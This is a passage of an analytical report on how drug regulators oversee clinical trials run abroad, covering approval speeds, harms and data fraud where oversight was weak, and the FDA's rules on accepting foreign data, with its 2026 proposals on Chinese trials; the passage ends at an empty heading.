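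The 380-day and 70-day figures aren't directly comparable because they cover different stages of the work. The 380 days include the time the sponsor spends finishing animal tests, making the drug and writing the application. A company going to Australia must also do much of this before its 70 days begin. It is fairer to compare the two countries from the point when the paperwork is ready. After that, ethics approval and contracts can delay an American trial for far longer than the FDA's 30-day review, so most of Australia's advantage at this stage is unrelated to whether a government scientist reads the toxicology report.

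Lighter oversight saves time earlier, while the company prepares its file. With no expert reviewer to satisfy, it can leave out tests that the reviewer might have asked for. HHS concedes that American sponsors often run studies the FDA doesn't need at this stage, because the agency never made clear what it does need. Some companies submit more than six months of data on the drug's shelf stability for a trial that will be over much sooner. A clearer FDA could remove that part of Australia's advantage without reviewing any less. (HHS is arguing for reform here, so it has a reason to make the American route look slow.)

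Australia's tax system also gives small companies a cash refund for part of their research spending, so the statistics don't show whether a start-up went there for the refund or to avoid the FDA.

Approval times elsewhere don't closely match how strict or rich a country is. *The International Polycap Study-3 (TIPS-3)*, a multinational trial of a combined heart pill, got permission in under three months in Tunisia and Colombia, about nine in Canada and Bangladesh, and about a year in Indonesia and Tanzania. Its organisers gave up in Brazil, China and Argentina after two years of trying. Sometimes the order of steps causes the delay. A contributor to Business Standard complained that some Indian government hospitals won't begin ethics review until the national regulator has finished, so sites open after five or six months, compared with two or three in Malaysia and South Korea. By the time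 the Indian sites open, an international trial may have all the patients it needs.

Speed matters most in Phase 1. These trials need only a few dozen volunteers, whom one good clinic can find almost anywhere, so the number of patients hardly limits the choice of country. A company with a single drug may also need human data before its money runs out. Hartmann's figures partly support this. After the European directive, Phase 1 applications fell from 462 to 340 a year in Germany and from 288 to 221 in France, while Phase 2 applications barely changed in either country. But German Phase 3 applications also fell, and Hartmann found no consistent pattern by phase across the six countries.

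Britain would have been the best test, because its Phase 1 trials in healthy volunteers went in a single step from needing no regulatory approval to needing authorisation. But no usable figures exist for the period before 2004, because the authorities did not count the trials they had exempted.

### Sponsors who cannot move

*The Unintended Consequences of Clinical Trials Regulations* (McMahon, Conway and colleagues, 2009) reports two predictions that critics made when regulators tightened the European rules. They expected drug companies to avoid the extra cost by moving trials to less developed countries, and they expected fewer academic trials. The evidence for the second prediction is much stronger. An EU-wide survey that Hartmann describes found 10.5% more company applications in 2007 than in 2003 and 25.6% fewer academic ones, although the academic fall was not statistically significant.

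It is almost impossible for a university doctor to move a trial abroad, because her patients, salary and colleagues are all at one hospital and she has no future sales to pay for a trial in Melbourne. If the rules add more work than her department can absorb, she gives up the trial. In Finland, drug trials without an outside commercial sponsor fell from about 90 in 2002 to 40 in 2010, according to *Clinical research in Finland in 2002 and 2007*.

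German childhood cancer specialists ran 33 studies in 2002 that tried to improve the use of existing treatments, but only two in 2017, according to *Academic treatment optimization studies in oncology and internal medicine*. Over the same period, the number of their registries, which record what happens to patients without testing a treatment, grew from 1 to 28. The doctors were evidently still interested in research, but they moved to a kind of study that the directive didn't cover, in the same hospitals and probably with many similar patients. In doing so, they gave up most of the trials that could have shown which treatment worked better.

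Italian academics had to follow the same directive but ran more trials, because their government paid part of the bill. Then in 2009, Italy set minimum insurance requirements for trials. Many institutions responded by limiting how many trials their staff could start, and academic trials fell for the first time in nine years. Companies could buy the insurance or move their trials to Spain, but a modest new cost was enough to stop hospital departments from studying worthwhile questions about cheap old drugs.

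## What happened to patients and data where oversight was thin?

Patients die even in well-run trials, so a death doesn't by itself show that oversight failed. In May 2024, Pfizer reported that a boy had died after receiving its gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease. The news was public within days, according to Landenberger (2024), in *Pfizer reports boy’s death in phase II DMD gene therapy study*, and an independent monitoring committee was examining the data with the company. The sign of failure to look for is a skipped review that would probably have changed the outcome.

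### Kano and St Kitts

In 1996, during a meningitis epidemic, Pfizer tested an experimental antibiotic, Trovan, on children at a hospital in Kano, northern Nigeria. About 100 children received Trovan and about 100 received ceftriaxone, an established drug. Five children died in the Trovan group and six in the ceftriaxone group, and some survivors had lasting disabilities.

The Washington Post brought the trial to wide attention four years later. The hospital had no ethics committee during the trial, and its medical director said someone had backdated the letter recording ethics approval. Families said nobody had told them the treatment was experimental. Pfizer maintained that parents had consented orally, and in 2009 it agreed to a $75 million settlement with Kano State without admitting wrongdoing.

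Meningitis kills many children even with treatment, so five deaths on Trovan and six on the comparison drug don't show that Trovan was more dangerous. The case against the trial is based on consent and the missing ethics review. A working ethics committee would at least have asked how doctors planned to explain an experiment to frightened parents during an epidemic.

The St Kitts trial is a clearer example of going abroad to avoid review. In 2016 William Halford, a microbiologist at Southern Illinois University, injected about 20 people on the Caribbean island with a live herpes vaccine he had designed. Most were Americans who flew in for the trial. He had no IND, and no ethics board oversaw the work. The government of St Kitts and Nevis said nobody had told it about the trial. Kaiser Health News uncovered the trial in 2017, shortly after Halford's death, and some participants later sued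 over side effects.

With 20 participants and no independent monitoring, nobody can say reliably whether the vaccine helped or hurt them. Investors nevertheless put several million dollars into Halford's company after the trial, although regulators were never likely to accept his data. (Halford had also injected people in Illinois hotel rooms in 2013, so going abroad wasn't the only way to avoid review.)

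### India's trial deaths, 2005 to 2012

More than 2,600 people died while taking part in clinical trials in India between 2005 and 2012, and nearly 12,000 suffered serious adverse effects, according to government data in The Pharmaceutical Journal. The government attributed 80 of the deaths (about 3%) and more than 500 of the adverse effects to the drugs being tested.

Campaigners have tended to use the first number and industry the second. Neither is a death rate, because neither accounts for how many people took part. Many trials enrol people with advanced cancer or heart disease, some of whom will die during the study whatever treatment they receive. But 80 may be too low. Chandra Gulhati, a health activist who edits an Indian medical journal, pointed out that the investigators who judged the cause of each death worked for the sponsor, and no independent body checked their judgements.

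The evidence of poor consent is more direct. One woman told The Pharmaceutical Journal that she joined a tuberculosis trial at 16 and signed a blank form each time she collected her 150 rupees (about $2.50). She thought the trial was harmless. Her aunt, who had cancer, received 700 rupees a visit, as much as she used to earn in a month of household work. Some consent forms were in English, which most rural patients couldn't read. Gulhati alleged that consent was perfunctory in at least 80 of 100 trials, though that figure is an activist's estimate, not the result of an audit.

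Swasthya Adhikar Manch, a health rights group, took complaints of this kind to the Supreme Court in 2012. It alleged that doctors in the state of Madhya Pradesh had enrolled people without proper consent and that injured participants or their families had not received adequate compensation. According to The Pharmaceutical Journal, payments had usually been 50,000 rupees (about $800), with a maximum of 300,000. The court halted new trials in 2013 because of problems with the oversight system, but it did not determine how many of the individual complaints were true.

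The case that did most to bring about the reforms was a study in India in which the vaccine was not shown to have injured anyone. PATH, an American non-profit, began the study with Indian authorities in 2009, and 24,777 adolescent girls received an already licensed vaccine against human papillomavirus, the main cause of cervical cancer. The Indian Council of Medical Research stopped the study in April 2010 after newspapers reported that seven girls had died. Investigators found no causal link between the vaccine and the deaths, but the Council's director-general admitted that the study had not followed the drug regulator's guidelines. A parliamentary committee later accused PATH of breaking the law, which PATH strongly disputed.

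So the Indian record establishes that consent and monitoring were often poor. It doesn't establish that thousands of people died of experimental drugs.

### Three deaths in Chinese hospital trials

Investigator-initiated trials in Chinese hospitals need approval from the hospital and its ethics committee, but not from the national drug regulator. Health authorities oversee them. In *Girl’s undisclosed death in gene-editing trial raises red flags*, McCarthy cites an analysis by Chinese researchers that counted more than 30,000 participants in such trials of cell and gene therapies since 2015, twice as many as in the trials the regulator oversees. In the summer of 2026, journalists revealed that three of these participants had died.

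The best documented of the three was a six-year-old girl with Snijders Blok-Campeau syndrome, a rare developmental disorder. It has no effective treatment but wasn't threatening her life, according to CBS News' *6-year-old girl dies in gene-editing trial, leading to scientist's firing*. Her parents asked Zilong Qiu, a neuroscientist at Shanghai Jiao Tong University School of Medicine, to develop a gene-editing therapy for her brain.

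央视新闻's *上海公布“交大医学院基因编辑研究事件”调查结果* (2026), published by China's state broadcaster, gives the full findings of a city investigation into the case. The hospital's ethics committee found the evidence on toxicity inadequate and asked for more, but approved the trial on 2 January 2025 without having received it. A safety study in monkeys, finished in February, showed warning signs, but Qiu's team didn't promptly pass the results to the doctor in charge of the trial. The parents signed a consent form that mentioned severe complications but didn't emphasize the risk of death. Doctors injected the girl on 24 March. She died a week later of a clotting disorder in the small blood vessels, which the ethics committee attributed to the therapy.

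Qiu's team therefore had the warning at least three weeks before the injection. If the team had filed an IND, an FDA reviewer would probably have seen the monkey data or noticed that they were missing. The ethics committee did notice, and had enough expertise to ask about them, but it went ahead without an answer.

The committee's lack of independence may have been the problem. By the time it voted, many people had reasons to want the trial to happen. A vice-president of the hospital chaired the committee, and the doctor in charge of the trial ran the hospital's research department. The parents had also paid 5.3 million yuan towards the research, including the viral vector and the animal tests. Investigators found that four researchers had accepted about 1.06 million yuan more in cash and gifts from the family, most of which went to one researcher at the hospital.

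Officials knew about the death long before the public did. The ethics committee ended the study two days after the girl died, and in September 2025 a district health department fined the hospital about $3,600, McCarthy reports. In February 2026, *Nature* published Qiu's work on the therapy in mice and monkeys, which did not mention the girl. The journal's deputy editor told Retraction Watch (2026) that nobody had told the journal that a human trial was planned. The public learned of the death in July 2026, sixteen months after it happened, from a joint investigation by Retraction Watch and *Science*.

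The city then dismissed Qiu and the paper's first author and barred both from publicly funded research projects for five years. Investigators found no fabricated data, but they found that the paper's description of its methods didn't match what the team had done. Some of the misconduct, such as the gifts, may have been new to the authorities. But the local regulator already knew that a child had died and that the trial was badly supervised when it imposed only a small fine.

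The second death was in a trial of a gene-editing therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, made by HuidaGene Therapeutics of Shanghai. The patient was the fourth and last boy to enrol. *半月内两起儿童基因编辑试验死亡事件曝光* (许, 2026) reports that the first boy had produced only traces of the intended protein on a low dose, and that the company raised the dose to about 100 trillion viral particles per kilogram of body weight. Its former chief executive acknowledged that severe side effects were a known risk at that level. The fourth boy died in August 2025 of respiratory failure during an extreme immune reaction.

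HuidaGene disclosed this a year later, after a long investigation by the news site STAT. According to The Straits Times' *Child dies in Chinese gene-editing trial* (2026), the company said it had reported the death on time through the hospital's ethics process and had submitted its analysis for peer review in January. The former chief executive said he left after failing to persuade the company to publish a full account. The label "investigator-initiated" is also doubtful, since SCGE's *Gene Therapy Trial Report* lists HuidaGene as the sponsor.

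High doses of the same type of virus have killed patients in other countries, including boys with Duchenne, so the FDA's approval would not have guaranteed a different result. But there is some reason to think outside review would have helped. Kiran Musunuru, a gene-editing scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, knew early on about both children's trials and expected them to go badly. "It had all the makings of a disaster," he said in *Three deaths in China shake trust* (Cross, 2026). He was recalling this after the event, but it suggests that a specialist with no stake in the projects could see the risks.

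The third patient, a man in his fifties with systemic sclerosis (an autoimmune disease that hardens the skin and organs), died in March 2026. He had received a therapy from RiboX Therapeutics that reprograms immune cells inside the body. Much less is known about this case, and the man had other serious medical conditions. In August the FDA reportedly cleared the therapy for American trials. RiboX told PharmaVoice that its IND had reported the death, so the FDA knew about a death that the public did not.

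Of the three cases, only RiboX clearly involves someone using a lightly reviewed trial as a step toward entering a stricter market. The girl's parents and doctors were all in China, and nobody had moved the research abroad.

Chinese rules at the time required hospitals to report such deaths to ethics committees and regulators but not to the public, according to Caixin Global (2026). American rules are more similar than the outrage in Congress might suggest. A company could also keep a death in a first American trial quiet, because INDs are secret and the registration rules have a gap for Phase 1. The larger difference is that an American government reviewer would have seen the file before the first injection.

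### Records that inspectors did not believe

Bad oversight can also spoil the data even when no participant is harmed. A generic drug maker must show that the body absorbs its copy in much the same way as the original. It usually pays a contract laboratory to give both versions to a few dozen healthy volunteers and measure drug levels in their blood.

In 2014 French inspectors visited GVK Biosciences, a laboratory in Hyderabad, and found that staff had manipulated volunteers' heart traces. The practice seemed to go back at least five years. The European Medicines Agency reviewed more than 1,000 forms and strengths of medicines that GVK had tested. In January 2015 it recommended suspending about 700 of them and keeping about 300 for which other data were good enough.

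The false heart traces did not prove that any generic was defective, because a heart trace doesn't measure how well the body absorbs a drug. The agency also had no evidence that the medicines were harmful or ineffective. But inspectors who catch a laboratory inventing one kind of record have little reason to trust its other records.

FDA inspectors found in 2015 that staff at Semler Research Centre in Bangalore had substituted and manipulated blood samples. If a technician takes two samples from a volunteer who swallowed the original drug and labels one as coming from the generic copy, the two drugs will look identical, however poor the copy is. In 2016, European regulators recommended suspending medicines that relied on Semler's tests.

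Foreign inspectors exposed both laboratories by examining the underlying records. An ethics committee would have been little help, because the study plans and the treatment of volunteers could have been acceptable. The patient cases came to light mainly through reporters, relatives and activists, with inspectors playing a much smaller part.

### Are foreign trials worse on average?

These cases don't show whether serious problems are more common in some countries than in others. Reporters and campaigners look for disasters, and inspectors pay attention to India partly because its laboratories test so many of the world's generics. A fair comparison would need the share of inspections with serious findings in each country, at sites chosen in the same way. The public argument is based on individual cases rather than on such a comparison.

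American research has failures too. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found serious deficiencies in 3% of the FDA's research inspections from 2012 to 2020. Comparing China's rate with that is difficult because the FDA inspected only 46 trial sites there between 2012 and March 2023, according to GAO figures reported by Caixin Global. At a rate of 3%, 46 inspections would produce one or two serious findings (46 × 0.03 = 1.4). If Chinese sites were twice as bad, there would be two or three. Chance could easily hide a difference that small.

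One comparison inside China has a similar weakness. Xiao Xiao, chairman of the gene-therapy company Belief BioMed, told 许 that both children died in investigator-initiated trials, while similar trials approved by the national regulator had caused no fatal side effects. Xiao could well be right that the regulator's review saves lives, but two deaths are too few to show it. About two thirds of participants in cell and gene therapy trials were in investigator-initiated ones, so even if both types were equally dangerous, both deaths would occur in those trials 44% of the time (2/3 × 2/3). Investigator-initiated trials may also test riskier treatments, which would produce more deaths even under identical review.

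When hospital trials stop, patients can lose one of the few routes to treatment for rare diseases, which companies see little profit in treating. In India, the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières said in 2015 that it had waited two years for permission to study patients with both HIV and tuberculosis. Trials also pay for equipment and give local doctors practice in research, although a badly run trial presumably teaches bad habits.

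China tightened its rules on 1 May 2026, after all three deaths but before the public knew of any of them. Hospitals must now file these trials with the authorities and publicly disclose information about them, and they face heavy penalties for breaches. People in the industry told Caixin Global that most advanced hospital trials had stopped as a result and that thousands of projects were waiting for approval. By late August the authorities had registered 93 studies, none involving gene editing.

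## How do drug regulators control trials they did not authorise?

The FDA had no power to stop the injections in the three Chinese trials in which patients died, and it can't fine the hospitals now. American law covers drug trials through its rules on commerce. The HHS Office of Inspector General explains that federal law bars unapproved drugs from interstate commerce, and that an investigational new drug application (IND) exempts a drug from that ban. A drug made in a Shanghai laboratory and given to patients in a Shanghai hospital never enters American commerce, so nobody needs the exemption.

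The FDA can control a foreign trial it did not authorise only later, if the sponsor wants to use the results to sell the drug in the United States or to start trials there. It does so through a data-acceptance rule, which sets out when a regulator will count foreign results. A clinic abroad is free to ignore the rule, but a sponsor that plans to sell the drug in the United States would be unwise to hire that clinic.

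### Conditions for a single foreign trial

The main American rule of this kind is section 312.120 of the federal drug regulations. According to the eCFR, the FDA will accept a well-designed and well-conducted foreign study that had no investigational new drug application (IND) if the researchers followed good clinical practice and the FDA can validate the data through an onsite inspection when it considers one necessary.

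The regulation has a short definition of good clinical practice (GCP) that includes ethics review and, except in some life-threatening emergencies, consent. The international guideline, whose latest version the FDA published in September 2025 (Bieze, 2025, *FDA Publishes ICH E6(R3)*), is much longer but only advisory. The FDA will accept a trial as evidence only if it meets the regulation's definition.

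The sponsor also has to describe how it met the standard. The regulation lists eleven items to cover, including the investigators' qualifications, the ethics committee's decision, how researchers obtained consent and any incentives they gave participants. So the Boston company that went to Melbourne still has to produce much of an IND's paperwork, but a reviewer reads it after the trial, too late to protect volunteers from a dangerous dose.

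An ethics committee's independence is hard to judge from the documents a sponsor submits. A vice-president of the hospital chaired the committee that approved the Shanghai gene-editing trial. If a sponsor relied on a trial like that, the FDA would receive the committee's name and address, a summary of its decision and a statement that it was properly constituted. The agency would receive the members' names and qualifications only if it asked for them.

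If a trial doesn't meet the conditions, the FDA won't accept it as support for an application but will still examine the data. A badly run trial can still reveal side effects, such as liver damage, and a sponsor shouldn't be able to withhold that evidence from the regulator because the trial was badly run. The FDA can also waive any of the requirements if it finds that doing so would serve public health.

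### When all the evidence is foreign

A company that wants approval based only on foreign trials must also satisfy the federal regulation *21 C.F.R. § 314.106 Foreign data*. The data must apply to the American population and American medical practice, the investigators must be of recognised competence, and the FDA must either consider the data valid without an inspection or be able to validate them through an inspection "or other appropriate means". An application that fails any of these conditions cannot be approved on the foreign data alone, according to FindLaw's *§ 21.314.106 Foreign data*, although the FDA says it will apply the policy flexibly, depending on the drug and the data.

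A foreign trial can fail the requirement that its data apply to Americans even if the researchers treated every patient well and kept perfect records. Patients abroad may have had different earlier treatments, or their doctors may compare the new drug with an older one that American doctors have stopped using.

The FDA does approve drugs based largely on Chinese evidence. Goodwin's *FDA Sharpens Its Pencil and Oversight Tools on Global Clinical Trial Data*, written by lawyers who advise drug companies, cites penpulimab, which the agency approved in April 2025. FDA inspectors had visited investigators in China, including three from a Phase 2 trial conducted only there. The drug treats cancer of the nasopharynx, the upper part of the throat. This cancer is rare in the United States and common in southern China, so finding enough American patients for a trial might have taken a very long time.

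### From Helsinki to good clinical practice

Until 2008, the FDA judged the ethics of these trials by the Declaration of Helsinki, a statement of principles from the World Medical Association. Researchers had to follow either the 1989 version of the declaration or the host country's law, whichever protected participants more. *Human Subject Protection* (2008), the FDA's final rule, replaced this requirement with good clinical practice (GCP).

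One practical reason was that the declaration says it is unethical to enrol people in a badly designed trial but gives no guidance on how to run a good one, whereas GCP covers monitoring and the reporting of side effects. The FDA also disliked depending on a text that the association could rewrite without the FDA's agreement, as it had in 2000. Paragraph 29 of the 2000 version said that researchers should test a new treatment against the best current one, and could use a placebo where no proven treatment existed. Paragraph 30 said that every participant should have access afterwards to the best treatment the study had identified. The FDA thought that paragraph 29 conflicted with the American legal standard for trial design, and that paragraph 30 concerned health policy outside its mission.

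Several of the 32 comments on the proposal were strongly critical. Critics pointed out that 82 national medical associations supported the declaration, while regulators and drug companies from the United States, Europe and Japan had written the GCP guideline. They expected the change to hurt people in poor countries most, since poverty and lack of education make people easier to exploit. Relias Media's *FDA amended rule on non-IND foreign trials criticized* reports that health advocates made the same complaint after the rule came out. The FDA answered that its definition of GCP already required researchers to protect participants' rights, safety and well-being, and that it didn't require domestic IND trials to follow the declaration either.

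Other critics suggested keeping both standards, because the declaration covers conflicts of interest and the duty to publish results, which the GCP guideline doesn't. The FDA replied that separate rules already dealt with investigators' financial interests, and that a 2007 law provided for public posting of results. That reply is weakest for Phase 1 trials, which are the most likely to go abroad, because the 2007 law doesn't cover them.

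The change also dropped the reference to stricter local law. Some commenters feared that the FDA could now accept data that researchers had collected illegally. The agency replied that sponsors had to obey local law anyway, and that the host country could stop a trial that broke it. A host country can do so only if it has enough inspectors. Where it has too few, the change removed the second reason to comply that the old rule had given sponsors.

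### The European rule

The European Union has a similar rule in its directive on medicines. Regulators may take a trial from outside the Union into account only if the researchers designed, ran and reported it on principles equivalent to the Union's own rules on ethics and GCP. The directive still cites the Declaration of Helsinki as an example of these ethical principles. Because the principles need only be equivalent, a trial can use a different kind of ethics committee or consent form, as long as participants get comparable protection.

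The EU's 2014 regulation on clinical trials applies the same idea earlier in a drug's development. If a company cites a foreign trial in an application to start one in Europe, the foreign trial must have met equivalent standards for participant safety and data reliability. For newer trials, the sponsor must also have entered the foreign trial in a public register before it began, or the authorities will disregard the results. Section 312.120 does not require registration, so a company can submit data from an unregistered Australian trial to US regulators but may be unable to use them in an application for a trial in the EU.

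### Sintilimab

The best-known test of the American rules came in 2022 and concerned sintilimab, an antibody that helps the immune system attack tumours by blocking a protein called PD-1. Innovent Biologics, a Chinese company, developed the drug, and the American company Eli Lilly bought the rights to sell it outside China. Their application to the FDA relied on a trial of 397 people with advanced lung cancer, all in China. The median time before the cancer grew or the patient died was 8.9 months with sintilimab and chemotherapy, compared with 5.0 months with a placebo and chemotherapy.

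That is a good result, but American patients could already take pembrolizumab (Keytruda), another PD-1 drug, with similar chemotherapy. A large international trial had shown that this combination helped people live longer than chemotherapy alone. China had not yet approved the combination when the sintilimab trial began in 2018, so chemotherapy alone was a reasonable comparison there. But the trial did not compare the two PD-1 drugs with each other, which was the comparison an American doctor choosing between them in 2022 needed.

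In February 2022 the FDA asked a panel of outside cancer specialists whether the companies should have to show that the results applied to American patients and practice before it decided on the drug. The panel voted 14 to 1 that they should. The FDA objected that every patient came from one country, that the comparison didn't match American treatment, and that the trial mainly measured delayed growth of the cancer, not survival. The companies had also designed the trial without consulting the agency. In March the FDA declined to approve the drug and recommended a trial in several countries that compared it with standard American treatment. Lilly gave up its rights to the drug later that year.

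The FDA's concerns extended beyond one drug. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Nixes Approvals Based Only on Foreign Data* reports that at least 25 applications based wholly or mainly on Chinese data were in development, on their way to the agency or under review. Richard Pazdur, then head of the FDA's cancer centre, made clear that the agency might raise similar objections to them. The companies replied that they had followed an international guideline on foreign data, which is meant to spare sponsors from repeating a trial in every country.

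Their argument has some force. Repeating a trial costs money and exposes more patients to an experiment, sometimes to answer a question that doctors have largely settled. Lilly had also promised to charge less than its rivals, and a cheaper PD-1 drug would have been useful to American patients, but the FDA doesn't weigh price. Still, the objection about the comparison was sound, and it would have been just as sound if the trial had taken place in Ohio. (It also came close to paragraph 29 of the declaration, which the FDA had refused to endorse: test the new drug against the best current treatment.)

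The refusal didn't bring any research back to the United States. None had left, because Innovent is a Chinese company that had tested its drug in China. Lilly withdrew rather than pay for another trial.

### Proposals since 2025

Congress and the administration have since proposed several ways to treat Chinese data more harshly, but no proposal that singles out China has become law.

| Measure | Content | Status in early December 2026 |
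|---|---|---|
| Sections 312.120 and 314.106 | Foreign data count if they meet GCP and the FDA can check them | Law |
| Draft executive order, September 2025 | Closer review and higher fees for Chinese data | Draft without legal force |
| House committee language, April 2026 | No data from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea in INDs | Non-binding |
| Lawmakers' letter, August 2026 | No Chinese data without a recent FDA inspection of the site | Request to the FDA |
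| FDA leaders' post, September 2026 | More foreign inspections, and publicity when a site blocks them | Enforcement plan under existing law |
| Fee discount | Up to half off the application fee for drugs with an American Phase 1 trial | Proposal, for trials after October 2027 |
| House Select Committee report, November 2026 | Restrict Chinese data, and ban data from military hospitals and Xinjiang | Recommendations |

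The New York Times reported the draft executive order in September 2025, and the White House said then that it wasn't actively considering it. The idea of using fees returned in 2026 as a discount for companies that keep trials in the United States. Huxiu (2026), a Chinese business site, reports that academics expect the discount to cost the FDA more than $71 million a year and to benefit mostly large companies. Rough arithmetic supports them. The fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.7 million in fiscal 2026, and the discount is worth about $2.3 million of that. If one in ten drugs that enter Phase 1 reaches an application, a company choosing where to give the first dose should value the discount at about $230,000, which it wouldn't receive for years. A small company can usually get its first application fee waived, so a start-up with one drug would usually gain nothing.

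The House language of April 2026 went much further. It would prevent the FDA from "accepting, reviewing, or considering" clinical data from sites in the four countries in support of an IND. Representative Andy Harris inserted the language, and it would take effect a year after the bill became law, according to Pink Sheet's *First-In-China Trials May Be ‘Counterproductive’ For Sponsors, US FDA CBER Official Says*. But it is in the committee's report, not the bill, so it would have no legal force even if Congress passed the bill, as Hogan Lovells' *House committee report signals limits on foreign clinical data* points out. BioCentury's *Proposed ban on China clinical trial data reflects deep concerns in Washington* (2026) described the language as unlikely to survive.

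The wording is seriously flawed as a safety measure. Existing rules require an IND to summarise earlier human experience with the drug, wherever it took place. RiboX says it told the FDA in its IND about the man who died in its Chinese trial. If the agency couldn't review or consider data from China, it might have had to ignore his death. The wording also covers only INDs, so the ban would not apply to a company that did all its testing in China and went to the FDA only for permission to sell the drug. Applications of that kind worried the agency most in 2022.

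The ban might not bring many early trials to the United States either. Hogan Lovells suggests that companies could consider running them in the European Union or Australia. Some might still go to China, since a company loses little when the FDA rejects a Phase 1 trial.

In August 2026 Representatives John Moolenaar and Ben Cline wrote to the FDA about the three deaths. BioSpace reports that they asked the agency to reject Chinese data unless it had recently audited the trial site. IANS's *US House panel seeks curbs on Chinese drug-trial data* (2026) gives the limit as 12 months. The FDA has averaged about four inspections of Chinese trial sites a year, so in practice this condition would exclude most Chinese data, even from sites that could pass an audit.

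### Sites that refuse inspectors

Two weeks after the letter, four senior FDA officials wrote in *Good Clinical Practices Are Not Optional* (2026) that the agency must be able to validate clinical data before using them, and that this standard "does not depend on geography". They didn't adopt the lawmakers' test or name China. Their blog post describes how the FDA means to use its existing powers and creates no new duties.

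Some foreign sites had turned FDA inspectors away. Others would let them in only if they signed agreements that limited the inspection or endorsed unrelated political principles, according to *The FDA Just Signaled It Will Throw Out Foreign Trial Data* (2026), a newsletter from the consultancy The FDA Group. The FDA said it would not sign. The House Select Committee later gave an example from its own investigation. It alleges that an investigator at a military hospital in Beijing obstructed the FDA in 2021 and 2024 by requiring inspectors to recognise China's claims over Taiwan, IANS reports. The allegation doesn't show that the hospital's data were false.

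Under the rules, the FDA can refuse data it can't check, even if it has found nothing wrong with them. It also has a separate power to throw out falsified data, even after a drug is on sale. If the remaining evidence is too weak to support the drug's approval, the FDA can withdraw the approval.

How much a sponsor loses depends on how many of its patients were at the blocked site. Suppose a trial of 600 people finds a benefit 2.5 times as large as its standard error, which is how far chance alone tends to move the result. By convention, this ratio must be at least about 1.96 for the trial to pass. If the benefit is the same at every site, the ratio falls with the square root of the number of patients. Dropping a site with 60 patients reduces it to 2.5 × √(540/600), or 2.37, and the trial still passes, but dropping a site with 300 reduces it to 2.5 × √(300/600), or 1.77, and the trial fails.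 A company can therefore protect itself by spreading patients over several countries, which the FDA also wants for medical reasons.

The officials promised more foreign inspections, including of Phase 1 trials, and better training for reviewers in spotting suspicious data. They also plan to publish more about inspection findings and about sites that refuse inspectors entry, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Reaffirms GCP Standards Amid Growing Concerns Over Foreign Clinical Trial Data* (2026). Publicity could work quite well, because a sponsor choosing a hospital often can't tell in advance whether it will admit an inspector. A public list of refusals would give sponsors a reason to avoid those hospitals before anyone enrolled a patient.

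The FDA has also tried to persuade companies not to start trials abroad. Vijay Kumar, who heads its office for cell and gene therapies, told a meeting in May 2026 that doing so might save time at first but prove "counterproductive" later. He said companies could miss the agency's new faster programmes and would have less experience with American sites when they needed them for Phase 3. But Applied Clinical Trials also quotes a consultant, Charlie Paterson, who says that staff losses at the FDA have led to more cautious advice and more clinical holds, and that companies are looking to other regulators as a result.

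### Rules about quality and rules about countries

A rule based on data quality treats careful clinics in Beijing and Boston alike. It also gives foreign hospitals a reason to improve, since keeping better records and allowing inspections make their data more valuable. A ban on a country's data gives them no such reason, because it would exclude an excellent hospital in Shanghai along with a fraudulent one.

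The best argument for a country-wide ban is that inspecting individual clinics misses some problems. An inspector can compare a signed consent form with a hospital record but can't tell whether a patient in Xinjiang felt free to refuse. If a government blocks inspections across a whole region, the FDA learns little by considering sites one at a time. A ban is also cheap to administer, and companies know about it before they spend any money.

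These reasons support a narrow rule better than a broad one. The Select Committee on the CCP says in *Select Committee Releases Prescription America* (2026) that Chinese officials impeded FDA inspections in Xinjiang and at military hospitals, and it wants the FDA to reject all data from both. If this is correct, section 312.120 already lets the agency refuse data it would have needed an inspection to validate, so a ban would mostly add certainty. According to the committee, five large drug companies have said they will start no more trials at Chinese military hospitals, so political pressure has achieved part of the ban's aim without a new law.

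The committee's other proposals go well beyond patient safety. It wants general restrictions on Chinese trial data, and its chairman, Moolenaar, said that "we cannot allow China to get ahead". In the House language from April, the Appropriations Committee likewise raised concerns about human rights, the speed of Chinese trials and the transfer of know-how. The last two concerns would remain even if every Chinese hospital met the FDA's standards, because patients in a fast trial aren't necessarily in danger and know-how can leak from an ethical one. The Select Committee on the CCP's *Endorsements Roll In for Select Committee’s Biotech Policy Recommendations* (2026) advertised support from the private sector within a day. This is unsurprising, since some American firms would gain from a rule that slowed their Chinese competitors.

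The committee also wants the United States to press for China's suspension from the International Council for Harmonisation, the body that maintains the GCP guideline. Suspension would not obviously help trial participants in China, though it might satisfy those who want to isolate a rival. The participants' best protection against careless researchers may be China's desire to have its data accepted abroad.

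The FDA officials insisted that their approach "is not protectionism", and the rule they described does apply to everyone. Public Citizen, a consumer group with no drugs to sell, welcomed their post in Worst Pills, Best Pills' *Ethical Challenges of Developing New Drugs Overseas* and urged the agency to follow through. But the officials also complained that Americans miss the chance to join trials held elsewhere, which does not affect whether the data are true. A senior FDA representative told BioSpace that the agency wants to bring early research home and saw a "level playing field" as part of that effort. The agency also plans to choose inspection sites partly by the risks in particular countries or regions. This is sensible if the risks differ, but a neutral rule can still affect mainly one country when inspectors look there most often.

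## What do data-acceptance rules miss?

Suppose the Boston company gives its new drug to thirty volunteers in Melbourne, several of them develop liver damage, and the company drops the drug. It has no results to submit to the FDA, so the agency's rules on foreign data never apply. Australian authorities may hear about the injuries, but according to the HHS Office of Inspector General, foreign regulators don't have to share their findings with the FDA. The agency might never know the trial took place.

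### Learning about a trial after it ends

If a sponsor tests a drug only abroad and doesn't consult the FDA, the agency usually finds out when the sponsor files an IND for later trials or applies to sell the drug. By then the volunteers have already taken it. Bollyky told Congress in July 2026 that the FDA learns about many first-in-human trials in China this way, by which time any harm to participants is "no longer reversible". The delay matters most in Phase 1, because hardly anyone has taken the drug before and the volunteers are often healthy people who get no medical benefit from it.

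A sponsor that expects the FDA to read its records later has a reason to keep good ones and obtain proper consent. But this does little to prevent honest mistakes. A company that misreads its animal data and sets the first dose too high believes the dose is safe, so the threat of rejection doesn't deter it. An FDA reviewer reading an IND might have spotted the error. The FDA might also accept the results afterwards, because a trial can follow good clinical practice (GCP) and still give people too much of a drug.

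In 2010 the Inspector General recommended that the FDA monitor foreign trials run without INDs and use their results, as they came in, to assess whether participants had faced extra risk. If they had, the agency should encourage sponsors to consult it or file INDs voluntarily, perhaps with incentives that would need a new law. The FDA agreed but promised only to explore whether it could count the marketing applications that contained such trials. That count would miss all trials of drugs whose sponsors never filed a marketing application.

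### Drugs the regulator never sees

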